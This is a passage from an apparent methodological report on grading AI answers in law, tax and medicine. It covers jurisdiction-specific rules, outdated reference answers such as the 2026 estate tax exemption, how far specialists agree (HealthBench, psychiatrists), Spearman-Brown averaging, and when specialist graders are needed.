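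Most legal benchmarks can't measure this kind of confusion because they cover only one legal system or test each one separately. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's later approval in China and on a legal representative's consent or approval in Germany. In California, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel it.

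The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues. Some ask the model to choose the right combination of conclusions for all three places, and others ask it to match each conclusion to its place. Models could do well on the first kind and still make many mistakes on the second, so a model with a good multiple-choice score can still confuse one place's law with another's. Models also often gave the right answer but had trouble citing the right law for it.

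CrossLex may overstate how well models perform. Before any lawyer saw a question, three AI models had to agree on its answer and cite acceptable sources. Questions that failed this check were rejected or rewritten, which probably removed some of the questions that most often confuse models.

### Specialists from another jurisdiction

A California tenancy lawyer grading the New York answer has a clear advantage over a generalist because they know that states set their own deadlines for deposits. If they notice that the home is in New York, they will look up the rule. But if they overlook the state, they may pass the answer at once because they know California's 21-day limit by heart. A generalist who has never heard of either limit would have to check.

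*JHealthBench-L* suggests how much medical knowledge carries over between countries. Of its 1,022 criteria, 240 were unchanged from the plain translation and 231 changed only in wording. A competent doctor from another country could probably have marked answers against most of these 471 criteria, which make up 46% of the total. At least 335 criteria, about a third, were changed to suit Japan. The rest had a mixture of changes or changes that fixed other problems.

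Whether a foreign specialist would do better than a local generalist on those 335 depends on the criterion. One involved knowing to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, which most Japanese adults know and a Brazilian cardiologist may not. Another concerned which form of heparin, a blood thinner, to give a patient who has to stop taking warfarin for a while, and the adapted version replaced one form with another to match Japanese practice. A Japanese generalist would probably not notice that there was a choice to make, but a Brazilian cardiologist would at least understand it and know what to look up.

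Surveys of doctors in different countries don't settle the matter. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The answers came from GPT-4, Meta AI and verified physicians. Physicians in every region ranked the physicians' answers last. GPT-4 ranked first overall, but Meta AI did slightly better in Europe and in a category called "Americas".

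Those two regional results each come from a single physician who ranked answers to only three questions. The survey also recorded which answer respondents preferred, without checking whether it was right for the patient's country. Doctors around the world could all prefer the same thorough answer even if the recommended drug is unavailable where the patient lives.

None of these studies had foreign specialists and generalists grade the same answers, so the case for treating them differently rests mainly on reasoning. Like other near-specialists, a specialist from another jurisdiction can probably judge some of an answer, namely whatever doesn't depend on local rules. They can also point out what might depend on those rules, but someone else should check it. Yang and colleagues assigned their legal reviewers by jurisdiction, which is safer than asking for lawyers in general.

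### When a location and a local source are enough

Checking official sources could address much of this without a specialist. If the question says that the home is in New York, anyone reading section 7-108 can mark the 21-day answer wrong within a minute. A developer could therefore record the location with each question, attach the local rule and have a generalist or an AI model grade the answers.

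Looking up the local rule should work when one official source gives a definite answer and the question contains the facts needed to apply it. Questions about emergency numbers, filing fees and whether a drug needs a prescription usually meet both conditions. In *JHealthBench-L*, physicians who reviewed the AI drafts kept most of the local details that GPT-5.5 had found in Japanese sources, which supports this.

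The deposit rules also show the method's limits. A California landlord who can't finish repairs within 21 days may send a good-faith estimate by then and the receipts later. New York's section 7-108 has no provision for estimates. A generalist can see that omission but can't tell whether a New York court has accepted an estimate anyway. Section 7-108 also excludes some homes from its main deposit rules, including certain rent-controlled flats and assisted living, so the grader needs to know the type of home as well as its location.

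A California landlord who keeps a deposit in "bad faith" may owe damages of up to twice its amount. Judging whether the landlord acted in bad faith takes someone who knows the local cases, as does judging whether notice came within a "reasonable" time.

Sometimes a person's location doesn't settle which state's rules apply. A person may live in New Jersey, work in New York for a company based in Texas, and have a contract that names Delaware law. If they ask whether their employer can stop them from joining a competitor, a grader could find an official source for each of the four states, but choosing between them takes a lawyer who knows when a court will follow the contract and when it will apply its own state's law.

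## Facts that go out of date

An answer can apply the right state's rule and still be wrong because the rule has changed. To judge whether an answer is current, a grader needs three dates: when the rule or evidence took effect, when the model gave its answer, and when the grading took place. If the grader relies on a reference answer, the date someone last checked that reference replaces the grading date.

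### An estate tax answer that expired in July 2025

The US federal estate tax takes 40% of what a person leaves above an exemption. A 2017 law doubled the exemption, but only through 2025. In final regulations (Federal Register, 2019), the Treasury wrote that on January 1, 2026 the exemption "will revert to $5 million as adjusted for inflation." The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, still said the exemption would halve when the 2017 provisions expired.

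President Trump signed a law on July 4, 2025 that set the federal estate tax exemption at $15 million for 2026. Without that law, the exemption would have been a little over $7 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform* (2025).

Suppose a man who never married dies in 2026 and leaves a taxable estate of $12 million. Under the new law, the estate owes no estate tax. With a $7 million exemption, it would have owed 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. Someone who believed the old answer might give property away early to avoid a tax their estate would never have owed. This could cost the family money, because a person who receives property as a gift usually takes over the giver's original cost and may owe income tax on its earlier growth when they sell. Heirs can treat inherited property as if they had bought it at its value on the day of the death,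 so nobody pays income tax on that growth.

The table shows how a grader could mark answers about the exemption for someone who dies in 2026.

| Model's answer | Reference answer | Grade | Right when given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $7 million (March 2025) | About $7 million (December 2024) | Correct | Yes |
| About $7 million (March 2025) | $15 million (August 2025) | Wrong | Yes |
| $15 million (September 2025) | About $7 million (December 2024) | Wrong | Yes |
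| About $7 million (September 2025) | About $7 million (December 2024) | Correct | No |

Whether the March answer should fail against the August reference depends on what the grade is for. A developer who wants to know whether users can rely on the answer today should fail it. But it would be unfair to compare that model with one that answered in September, after the law had changed. Failing the September answer of $15 million is a mistake, because it penalises the model for being up to date.

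Outdated reference answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the correct answers to 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions have changed. Two models each get 72 of the other 90 right. On the 10 changed questions, the newer model gives the current answer eight times and the older model gives the expired answer eight times. The newer model should score 80 and the older one 72, but the old answer key reverses those scores. Training on those grades would reward expired answers.

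Graders also need to know when a new rule starts to apply. The July 2025 law did not raise the estate tax exemption until January 2026, so the right figure for someone who died in August 2025 was still $13.99 million. A grader who had just read about the new law might wrongly fail that answer. But the same law raised the standard deduction, the amount most people can subtract from their income before tax, for all of 2025. For single people, it became $15,750 (IRS, 2025). An answer about the 2025 deduction that was correct that spring was therefore wrong by the end of July.

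A rubric can reward answers that prepare the user for such changes. In March 2025, the best answer would have been that the exemption was due to fall to about $7 million in 2026 unless Congress changed the law. A user who reread that advice in the autumn would have known to check whether Congress had changed the law.

### Official pages that still give the old rule

A generalist who searched the web could easily have found confirmation of the outdated answer. In August 2026, the IRS's *Estate and Gift Tax FAQs* still described the exemption as "due to revert to its pre-2018 level of $5 million" in 2026. Another page on the same site, *Frequently asked questions on estate taxes*, gave the correct figure of $15 million.

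The old FAQ, the 2019 regulations and the 2024 brief for Congress all come from official bodies and agree with one another. But they describe the same 2017 law, so the three together are hardly better evidence than one. The FAQ's disclaimer that nobody may rely on it as legal authority might make a careful grader look further, but the grader couldn't tell from it that the law has changed.

The wording of the question can also lead a grader to outdated pages. A search for how far the exemption "drops in 2026" is likely to return pages written when people expected a drop. A tax specialist would know that the higher exemption was temporary and that Congress might extend it, so they would look for a newer law. Generalists instructed to search for changes since the date of each source could do the same, but someone has to know which facts need that search.

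Official documents can also become irrelevant without anyone withdrawing them. The 2019 regulations protected people who made large gifts before 2026 from losing the benefit if the exemption later fell. The new law made those rules irrelevant because the exemption will not fall, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. A grader who looked only for a notice of repeal could miss this.

Court decisions can also go out of date. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The old decision is still easy to find, and thousands of later decisions cite it with approval. Legal databases flag overruled cases, so a generalist with access to one could catch an answer that treats *Chevron* as current law. But the Court left in place earlier rulings that had used *Chevron* to uphold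 particular agency actions, so a grader who rejected every answer that relied on one of those rulings would reject some correct answers.

### How quickly professional knowledge expires

Some facts go out of date on a known schedule. A table in the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* shows that the estate tax exemption has changed every year since 2011, and for 2027 it will rise again, to $15.48 million. According to IBTimes UK's *IRS Announces Bigger Estate and Gift Tax Exemption for 2027*, that year's adjustments cover almost 70 tax provisions. The IRS publishes these figures each autumn, so a developer can plan to update the reference answers then.

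Graders who rely on memory may be more likely to miss a change in a figure that changes less often, because the amount they remember can stay correct for years. The amount a person can give each recipient every year without using any of the lifetime exemption stayed at $14,000 from 2013 through 2017 and was $19,000 in both 2025 and 2026. The National Law Review's *IRS Issues 2027 Inflationary Adjustments* explains that this amount moves only in steps of $1,000. It will be $20,000 in 2027.

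Other rules have an end date that Congress may change. *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (Sweet, 2026) reports that new deductions for tips, overtime pay and people aged 65 or over are due to end after 2028. If Congress extends them, pages that correctly describe the 2028 deadline will become misleading in the same way as the old estate tax FAQ. Even the $15 million exemption is permanent only in that it has no end date. *IRS Publishes Increases To Exemptions And Exclusions For 2027* (Legal 500, 2026) warns that Congress could still change the 2027 figures.

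Medical guidance has no single annual update. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines sponsored by a US health agency and estimated that about half were out of date after 5.8 years. They recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

Reference works for doctors can change faster because their editors don't wait for a full new guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues used an AI model to compare the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the American edition of BMJ Best Practice. In those nine months, the editors had revised 283 topics, and 140 of them had substantive changes, such as a different diagnostic threshold or first-choice drug. Those 140 are about 40% of the 354 American articles in the collection. An article counted if it had even one important change, so the share of individual recommendations that changed is probably much smaller.

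### Tests with new and old guidance

Bergamaschi and colleagues turned those changes into 630 patient scenarios and gave them to seven Gemini models. Given only the scenario, the models fully followed the updated guidance 70.9% of the time on average, and they often fell back on the old recommendation. Adding a web search raised the average by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the revised article raised it by 15.0. The search ran only once per scenario and could miss a recent revision or return older pages.

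When the researchers supplied the old article instead, every model did much worse than it had with no article. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but an AI grader would probably also follow an outdated reference. A developer might attach an official source to each question to avoid paying specialists, but this could do harm if nobody keeps the source up to date. The scores come from an AI grader that the researchers had not checked against physicians on these scenarios, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

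*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much wider range of guidelines. Its benchmark, CPGBench, has 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, an AI model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

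In the first test, a model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. In the second, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply included the recommendation. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
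|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (a medical model) | 71% | 5% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |

Models recognised a recommendation shown to them far more often than they used it unprompted. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause death or severe harm, every model followed the guidance slightly less often than on the full set. The models also usually couldn't give the right guideline title. This matters for grading because a grader can't check whether a guideline has been replaced without knowing which one the answer relies on.

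A reply that didn't include the recommendation was not necessarily bad advice, since the model might have asked a sensible question first or suggested another acceptable treatment. The grading was also less certain than its reported kappa of 0.70 against human graders suggests, because that figure leaves out replies that people judged to be partial matches, about 44% of those they checked. GPT-4o had to mark each of these partial matches as either following the recommendation or not.

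CPGBench may contain expired reference answers. Tan and colleagues left out documents that a website had marked as archived, but kept everything from websites that gave no status. A model that followed a 2024 guideline could therefore lose points for differing from the 2016 version. The overall scores don't show how often this happened.

A newer guideline doesn't always make the old advice wrong. Tan and colleagues looked at 20 cases to learn how GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could give answers that matched guidelines published later. One reason was that new editions often repeat old recommendations. American guidance for the 2024–25 flu season, for example, still advised yearly vaccination for everyone aged six months or older unless there was a medical reason against it. Some other matches came from loose grading, as when GPT-4o received credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general although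 the guideline recommended one specific drug. An answer that cites an old edition may still be correct, so graders need to compare its recommendations with the current ones.

### Linking each criterion to a dated source

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which of a benchmark's grading criteria a new guideline affects. The benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 questions and cases with 6,411 criteria. Physicians linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a record of the passage supporting it. The record includes the document's publisher, year and version and, where relevant, the region, type of patient, units and threshold.

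An AI tool searched about 40,000 approved documents and warned the physicians if a criterion lacked support or the evidence didn't fit the patient. The physicians used the latest valid version of each document unless they had a good reason to use an earlier one and had confirmed that the changes between versions didn't affect the criterion. Independent experts settled conflicts between guidelines.

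A similar record for the estate tax question might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | States that the exemption is $15 million |
| Source | Section 2010(c)(3) of the tax code, as amended by Public Law 119-21 |
| Applies to | People who die in 2026 |
| Jurisdiction | US federal tax only |
| Date of the change | July 4, 2025 |
| Last checked | December 5, 2026 |

If Congress amends section 2010 again, the developer can search for every criterion that cites it and recheck only those. A record like this would also help explain the 28 HealthBench Professional criteria that seem to contradict a guideline, because it would show which edition of the guideline, if any, the physician used.

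Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested how well their records work when a guideline changes. Someone also has to notice the change, which may come from a document other than the one linked to the criterion. If a developer had linked the estate tax criterion only to the 2019 regulations, checking for a new version of those regulations in July 2025 might not have revealed the change, because it came from a new statute. The records also cannot supply a missing criterion, such as a warning about a newly discovered drug interaction.

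The benchmark's results are also a reason not to rely on multiple-choice questions alone to test whether a model is up to date. Each of the ten models correctly answered at least 311 of the 319 questions about guidelines, whose wrong options included outdated recommendations. But these questions named the guideline and listed the right answer among the options. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' open-ended scenarios, models had to recall the new guidance without either kind of help, and they often gave the old recommendation. The two studies used different models and guidelines, so the comparison is only suggestive.

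### When guidelines or specialists are behind

The latest version of a source can still be behind the evidence. In 2018, three large trials found little or no net benefit from daily aspirin for people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. In 2019, two American heart associations advised against its routine use in people over 70. But the US Preventive Services Task Force didn't replace its 2016 guidance, which recommended aspirin for some people in their fifties, until 2022. Before then, a grader who knew exactly which version was current could have passed an answer that many cardiologists would have questioned.

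A cardiologist who had read the trials could have recognised the problem, which is a good argument for specialist review. But one who had stopped following the research might have recommended aspirin from habit. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 published evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 52% of them, the doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured. They did better on every outcome in only one evaluation. Experience doesn't guarantee current knowledge, though it may help with judgement that those studies didn't measure.

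A specialist with outdated knowledge may be harder to correct than a generalist, who expects to look things up. An estate lawyer who retired in early 2025 might have spent years warning clients that the estate tax exemption would halve, and could mark the correct answer of $15 million wrong without checking. Specialist graders therefore need recent practice as well as qualifications. Even active practitioners fall behind on questions they seldom see, so a developer could ask them to record the source and its date with each verdict. Looking up the source gives them a chance to notice that the rule has changed.

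## How far specialists agree with one another

Well-qualified specialists can all check the latest sources and still reach different verdicts on the same answer. Professionals from the same occupation agreed on 71% of comparisons in *GDPval*, and the Allen Institute's annotators agreed on 55%. Critics of specialist grading conclude that specialists are not a gold standard, and that a cheaper grader is good enough if it agrees with specialists as often as they agree with one another.

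How strong this objection is depends on why specialists disagree. A developer can fix a disagreement caused by a question that leaves out the patient's age by rewriting the question, but can't settle a dispute about what good care is by hiring more specialists.

### What physicians disagreed about in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, for which physicians checked AI answers against 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. In each case, at least two physicians decided whether one AI answer in one conversation met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Together, the two disagreement rates imply a kappa of roughly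 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in verdicts came from. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

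Some of that 81.8% reflects real differences between answers, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement. For example, one answer may recommend urgent care while another doesn't, and both physicians may notice. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that roughly 60% of all the variation came from physicians judging the same case differently. So a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points probably came from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

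Most of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for little of the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and the wording of the criteria had only a small effect. Physicians disagreed no less when grading in their own specialty. But the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the conversations they graded, so this last result is weak evidence about whether near-specialists do as well as specialists.

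Missing information had a clearer effect on agreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left something out or written ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

A possible explanation is that physicians can agree when the evidence on a treatment is divided and that a good answer should admit it. But if a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a ten-year-old, and they will want the answer to give different advice. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians may have applied different criteria to the conversations with missing information.

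Some disagreement may also arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies and repeated their first diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) only 53% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Agreement was even lower in a study of mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description of each point, and began with a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences. Their intraclass correlations still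 ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. These figures are for a single grader, so at most about 30% of the variation in one psychiatrist's scores on any scale reflected shared views of the replies.

The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply made the limits of an AI model clear. Expert C scored 332 of the 360 replies 2 on this scale. In an interview, Expert C explained that to score high, a reply had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4, Expert C scored 163 a 2.

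The psychiatrists also differed more broadly in their interviews. Expert A always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would lead the person to close the chat and not try again. Expert C thought that a reply suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another. The psychiatrists also had to imagine who was asking, and Expert B pointed out that two graders might imagine different people. This problem is much like the missing context in HealthBench.

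The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on replies about ADHD.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, and that more practice or discussion would not have resolved this. Their evidence is limited because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so nobody can tell whether a difference comes from a school of practice or a personal habit. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it isn't clear what Expert C's high scores on them mean.

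Part of the disagreement also looks fixable. Expert C's rule could be written as a simple criterion, "States that it is an AI and not a professional", and all three psychiatrists would probably agree on which replies met it. They would still disagree about whether to require the statement, but the developer could settle that once, before anyone graded 360 replies.

### Where specialists nearly always agree

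Specialists agree much more closely when the criteria are concrete. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to turn Korean court judgments into lists of the issues each court had decided. In a dispute over life insurance, for example, one issue might be whether an outside event caused the death. Two groups of licensed lawyers then recorded whether AI answers to 44 cases raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Agreement on the resulting scores (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.87.

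The court had already decided the dispute, so the lawyers did not have to decide how it should have ended. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge had discretion, such as choosing a prison sentence within a range. Half of each score depended on whether the answer predicted the court's final order, which is easy to check, so the lawyers may have agreed less about individual issues than about total scores.

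At Google DeepMind, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested AI models on professional tasks that involve reading drawings, scans and charts. Three experts in the relevant field graded one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks, and any two of them agreed on 99.8% of criteria. Singh and colleagues expected this because each criterion specifies the value, tolerance or required field to look for. They measured agreement only on the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor ones could differ.

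An AI grader that never saw the task's source files agreed with these experts 96.2% of the time. The experts who wrote the rubrics had already put most of the necessary knowledge into the criteria, so specialists may be least needed for marking where they agree most.

Agreement in other professional work falls in between. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience applied rubrics to research reports and agreed 81% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.62. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that graders of financial models seldom disagreed about whether the numbers were right, but disagreed more about whether someone else could check and maintain the model.

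The same specialists can agree closely on one criterion and much less on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, two experts rated the same 60 replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user said. Differences in the two experts' training can't explain that gap.

These studies suggest that specialists agree when the case contains the facts they need, the profession or a court has settled what counts as correct, and the criterion states this explicitly. The psychiatrists often had none of these. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistics and an intraclass correlation also falls when the answers are of similar quality. But this is unlikely to explain a range from near-perfect agreement to almost none.

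Concrete criteria can also hide specialists' disagreement about what the criteria should be. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics that different clinicians had written for the same cases. The median Kendall's tau between two clinicians' rubric-based rankings of the same ten AI-written notes was 0.38 to 0.43, so their rubrics typically put about 70% of the pairs of notes in the same order. If two clinicians had marked the notes with the same rubric, they might have agreed closely, and the differences between rubrics would have gone unnoticed.

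Faulty questions and reference answers cause disagreement too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by the Russian technology company Yandex, describes how specialists built tests of medical and legal knowledge. One expert wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third reviewed the disagreements. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often because a question was ambiguous or left out a necessary condition. The figure doesn't measure how often the first expert was wrong, because some corrections changed only the question's wording, and the third expert had no reason to look at mistakes that the first two shared.

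### How many graders an average needs

If graders differ because of slips, tiredness or a hasty reading, a developer can average their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts how much this helps. Suppose real differences between answers contribute a variance of T to one grader's scores, and that grader's errors contribute E. The grader's reliability is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k graders with unrelated errors leaves T unchanged and reduces E to E/k, so the reliability of the average is

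T / (T + E/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the psychiatrists' scores on active listening, r is 0.295, so three graders give a reliability of 0.885 / 1.59 ≈ 0.56. Rearranging the formula for a reliability of 0.8 gives the number of graders needed, k = 4 × (1 − r) / r.

| What the psychiatrists scored | One grader | Average of three | Graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
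| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Clarity about the AI's limits | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Few developers could pay 42 psychiatrists to score every reply, but the formula can be accurate. In *Better Together*, a study of people grading intelligence reports against a rubric, the average of two graders' scores had a reliability of 0.498. From that figure, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.88 for the average of 15 graders, and the actual reliability was 0.897.

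Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, note that textbooks usually derive the formula for equivalent test questions. They prove that it also describes how the reliability of a long test grows if the questions are a random sample from a large pool and their errors are unrelated. For graders, the comparable requirement is that new ones resemble those already hired. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a child's parents as graders, since a researcher can't recruit more of them. Similarly, a developer who has hired every available specialist in a rare disease will have to recruit near-specialists next.

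Averaging also can't resolve a difference between schools of practice. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share Expert A's standard for clarity about the AI's limits and would give a reply a 4, and the other half share Expert C's and would give it a 2. With more graders, the average would get closer to 3, a score none of them would give. If three-quarters of the panel shared Expert A's standard, the average would be 3.5. A reliability of 0.8 would mean that another large panel with the same mix of views would score the replies similarly, but it would not show which standard is right.

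### Agreement is not accuracy

Grades are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Suppose five generalists grade the ibuprofen answer for the user on lithium, and none of them knows about the interaction. All five pass it, so they agree perfectly and are all wrong. If four of five pharmacists fail the answer and the fifth overlooks the lithium, the pharmacists agree less, but their grades are much more valid.

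Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators missed about four-fifths of the errors that later reviewers found. Pairs of annotators still gave the same verdict 85% of the time, mainly because they rarely flagged anything.

Relying on the annotators' agreement would also have hidden GPT-5's usefulness as an error detector. Only 2% of the errors it flagged counted as real when Cecil and Freedman used the annotators' unanimous verdicts as the answer key, but 90% did when they added the medical experts' verdicts. GPT-5's comments may have swayed the experts, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

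A cheaper grader may agree with specialists as often as they agree with one another and still not be good enough, because it may misgrade answers that the specialists agree about. Suppose two pharmacists grade 100 answers, agreeing on 80 clear ones and disagreeing on 20 borderline ones. An AI grader sides with each pharmacist on ten of the borderline answers and misgrades ten of the clear ones. It then agrees with each pharmacist on 80 answers, as often as they agree with each other, even if the ten it misgraded include the most dangerous advice in the set. A developer who wants to replace specialists should therefore check how the AI grader does on the answers that specialists agree about.

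Low agreement among specialists still limits how accurate one grader's scores can be. Under the same assumptions as the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between a grader's scores and the true quality of the answers can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. For the psychiatrists, that maximum is 0.54 on active listening and 0.29 on clarity about the AI's limits, so a developer shouldn't treat one psychiatrist's score on either scale as the truth.

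### Majority vote, discussion and adjudication

Developers usually need one verdict per answer, and the way they combine several specialists' verdicts affects the result. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists first graded photographs separately for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus.

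Each specialist alone had detected 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease in that consensus. A majority vote would have detected 88%, and the remaining 12% emerged only through discussion. A colleague might point out, for instance, that what looks like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel is dust on the camera lens. The specialists also found that the standard definitions were ambiguous at the boundaries between grades, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they had agreed on more precise ones. The comparison favours discussion because it treats the outcome of the discussion as correct, but a colleague who correctly identifies dust is still providing real information.

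A majority vote takes little effort and keeps the graders independent, but it can overrule the one specialist who noticed a drug interaction. It can also make disagreement look smaller than it is. Three graders who can only pass or fail an answer, for example, will always produce a majority. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts chose the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

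Discussion between specialists reveals missed facts, but it takes more of their time and may favour whoever argues best. Jafari and colleagues worry that the scores would measure conformity rather than independent judgement after a long discussion. Krause's specialists graded alone first, so there was a record of each one's view before they heard the others.

In adjudication, another specialist decides the cases on which the first graders disagreed, as in Yandex's tests. This takes less time than a full discussion, and the adjudicator can look up disputed facts. But when the graders have different standards, the result depends on who adjudicates. Expert A and Expert C, for example, would settle most of the disputes about the AI's limits in opposite ways. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), one radiologist and two trainees regraded a set of knee X-rays and agreed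 on new labels. The study appropriately describes these labels as a competing expert reference, not a proven improvement on the original ones.

An AI grader's apparent accuracy also depends on how its agreement with experts is measured. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI graders in medicine, describes one that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A developer could make the grader look far better by reporting only the first figure.

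Another option is to report the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking specialists to state their approach before they grade, and keeping the scores from different approaches separate. They also suggest that where specialists disagree most, a model should behave more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. Borgohain and Mariathas propose reporting results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they disagreed, so that a model isn't marked wrong merely because its answer matches that of a minority of physicians.

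Separate scores are harder to use in training, where the developer usually needs a single grade for each reply. If psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI, the developer has to choose a rule. Averaging the scores is also a choice, and no psychiatrist in the study had argued for it.

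## Deciding when specialists are needed and arranging their review

Few evaluations need specialists to grade everything. A developer can work out which parts do by asking three questions, in order, about each quality they want to grade:

1. Does a correct grade depend on a professional standard, a jurisdiction, a date or a choice of method? If not, generalists can do the grading.
2. If it does, can a generalist settle the matter from one named, current source? If so, a generalist or an AI grader can do the grading with that source.
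3. If no single source settles it, could a missed error harm someone or reverse the result of the evaluation? If so, specialists should do the grading. If not, cheaper graders are enough, provided that specialists check a sample.

One answer may need more than one kind of grader. A patient can judge whether advice about a new medicine is clear, while a pharmacist judges whether the dose is safe. Someone who knows the field should also help answer the questions, since a generalist may not realise that a deadline varies by state or that the law changed last summer.

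Missed errors are more likely to reverse a result when the scores are close. If one model scores 3 points higher than another and the graders may be missing errors in 5% of answers, the ranking could be wrong. The same rate of missed errors is much less likely to reverse a 30-point lead.

Harm depends on how bad the consequences are and whether anyone can put them right. Someone who is told the wrong filing fee may have to pay the difference, but nobody can undo an overdose. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* similarly explains that the state is less willing to allow trials of a medical use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

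### Three tasks with different outcomes

| | Tone of a patient leaflet | Filing deadline | Drug plan or contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a standard, place, date or method? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can one current source settle it? | Not needed | Usually | No |
| Could a missed error do serious harm? | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Who should grade it | Generalists, ideally patients | Generalists or an AI grader with the rule | Specialists |

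Patients are the best judges of whether a leaflet about knee surgery sounds kind or frightening, but a surgeon or specialist nurse should check its advice on when to call the hospital.

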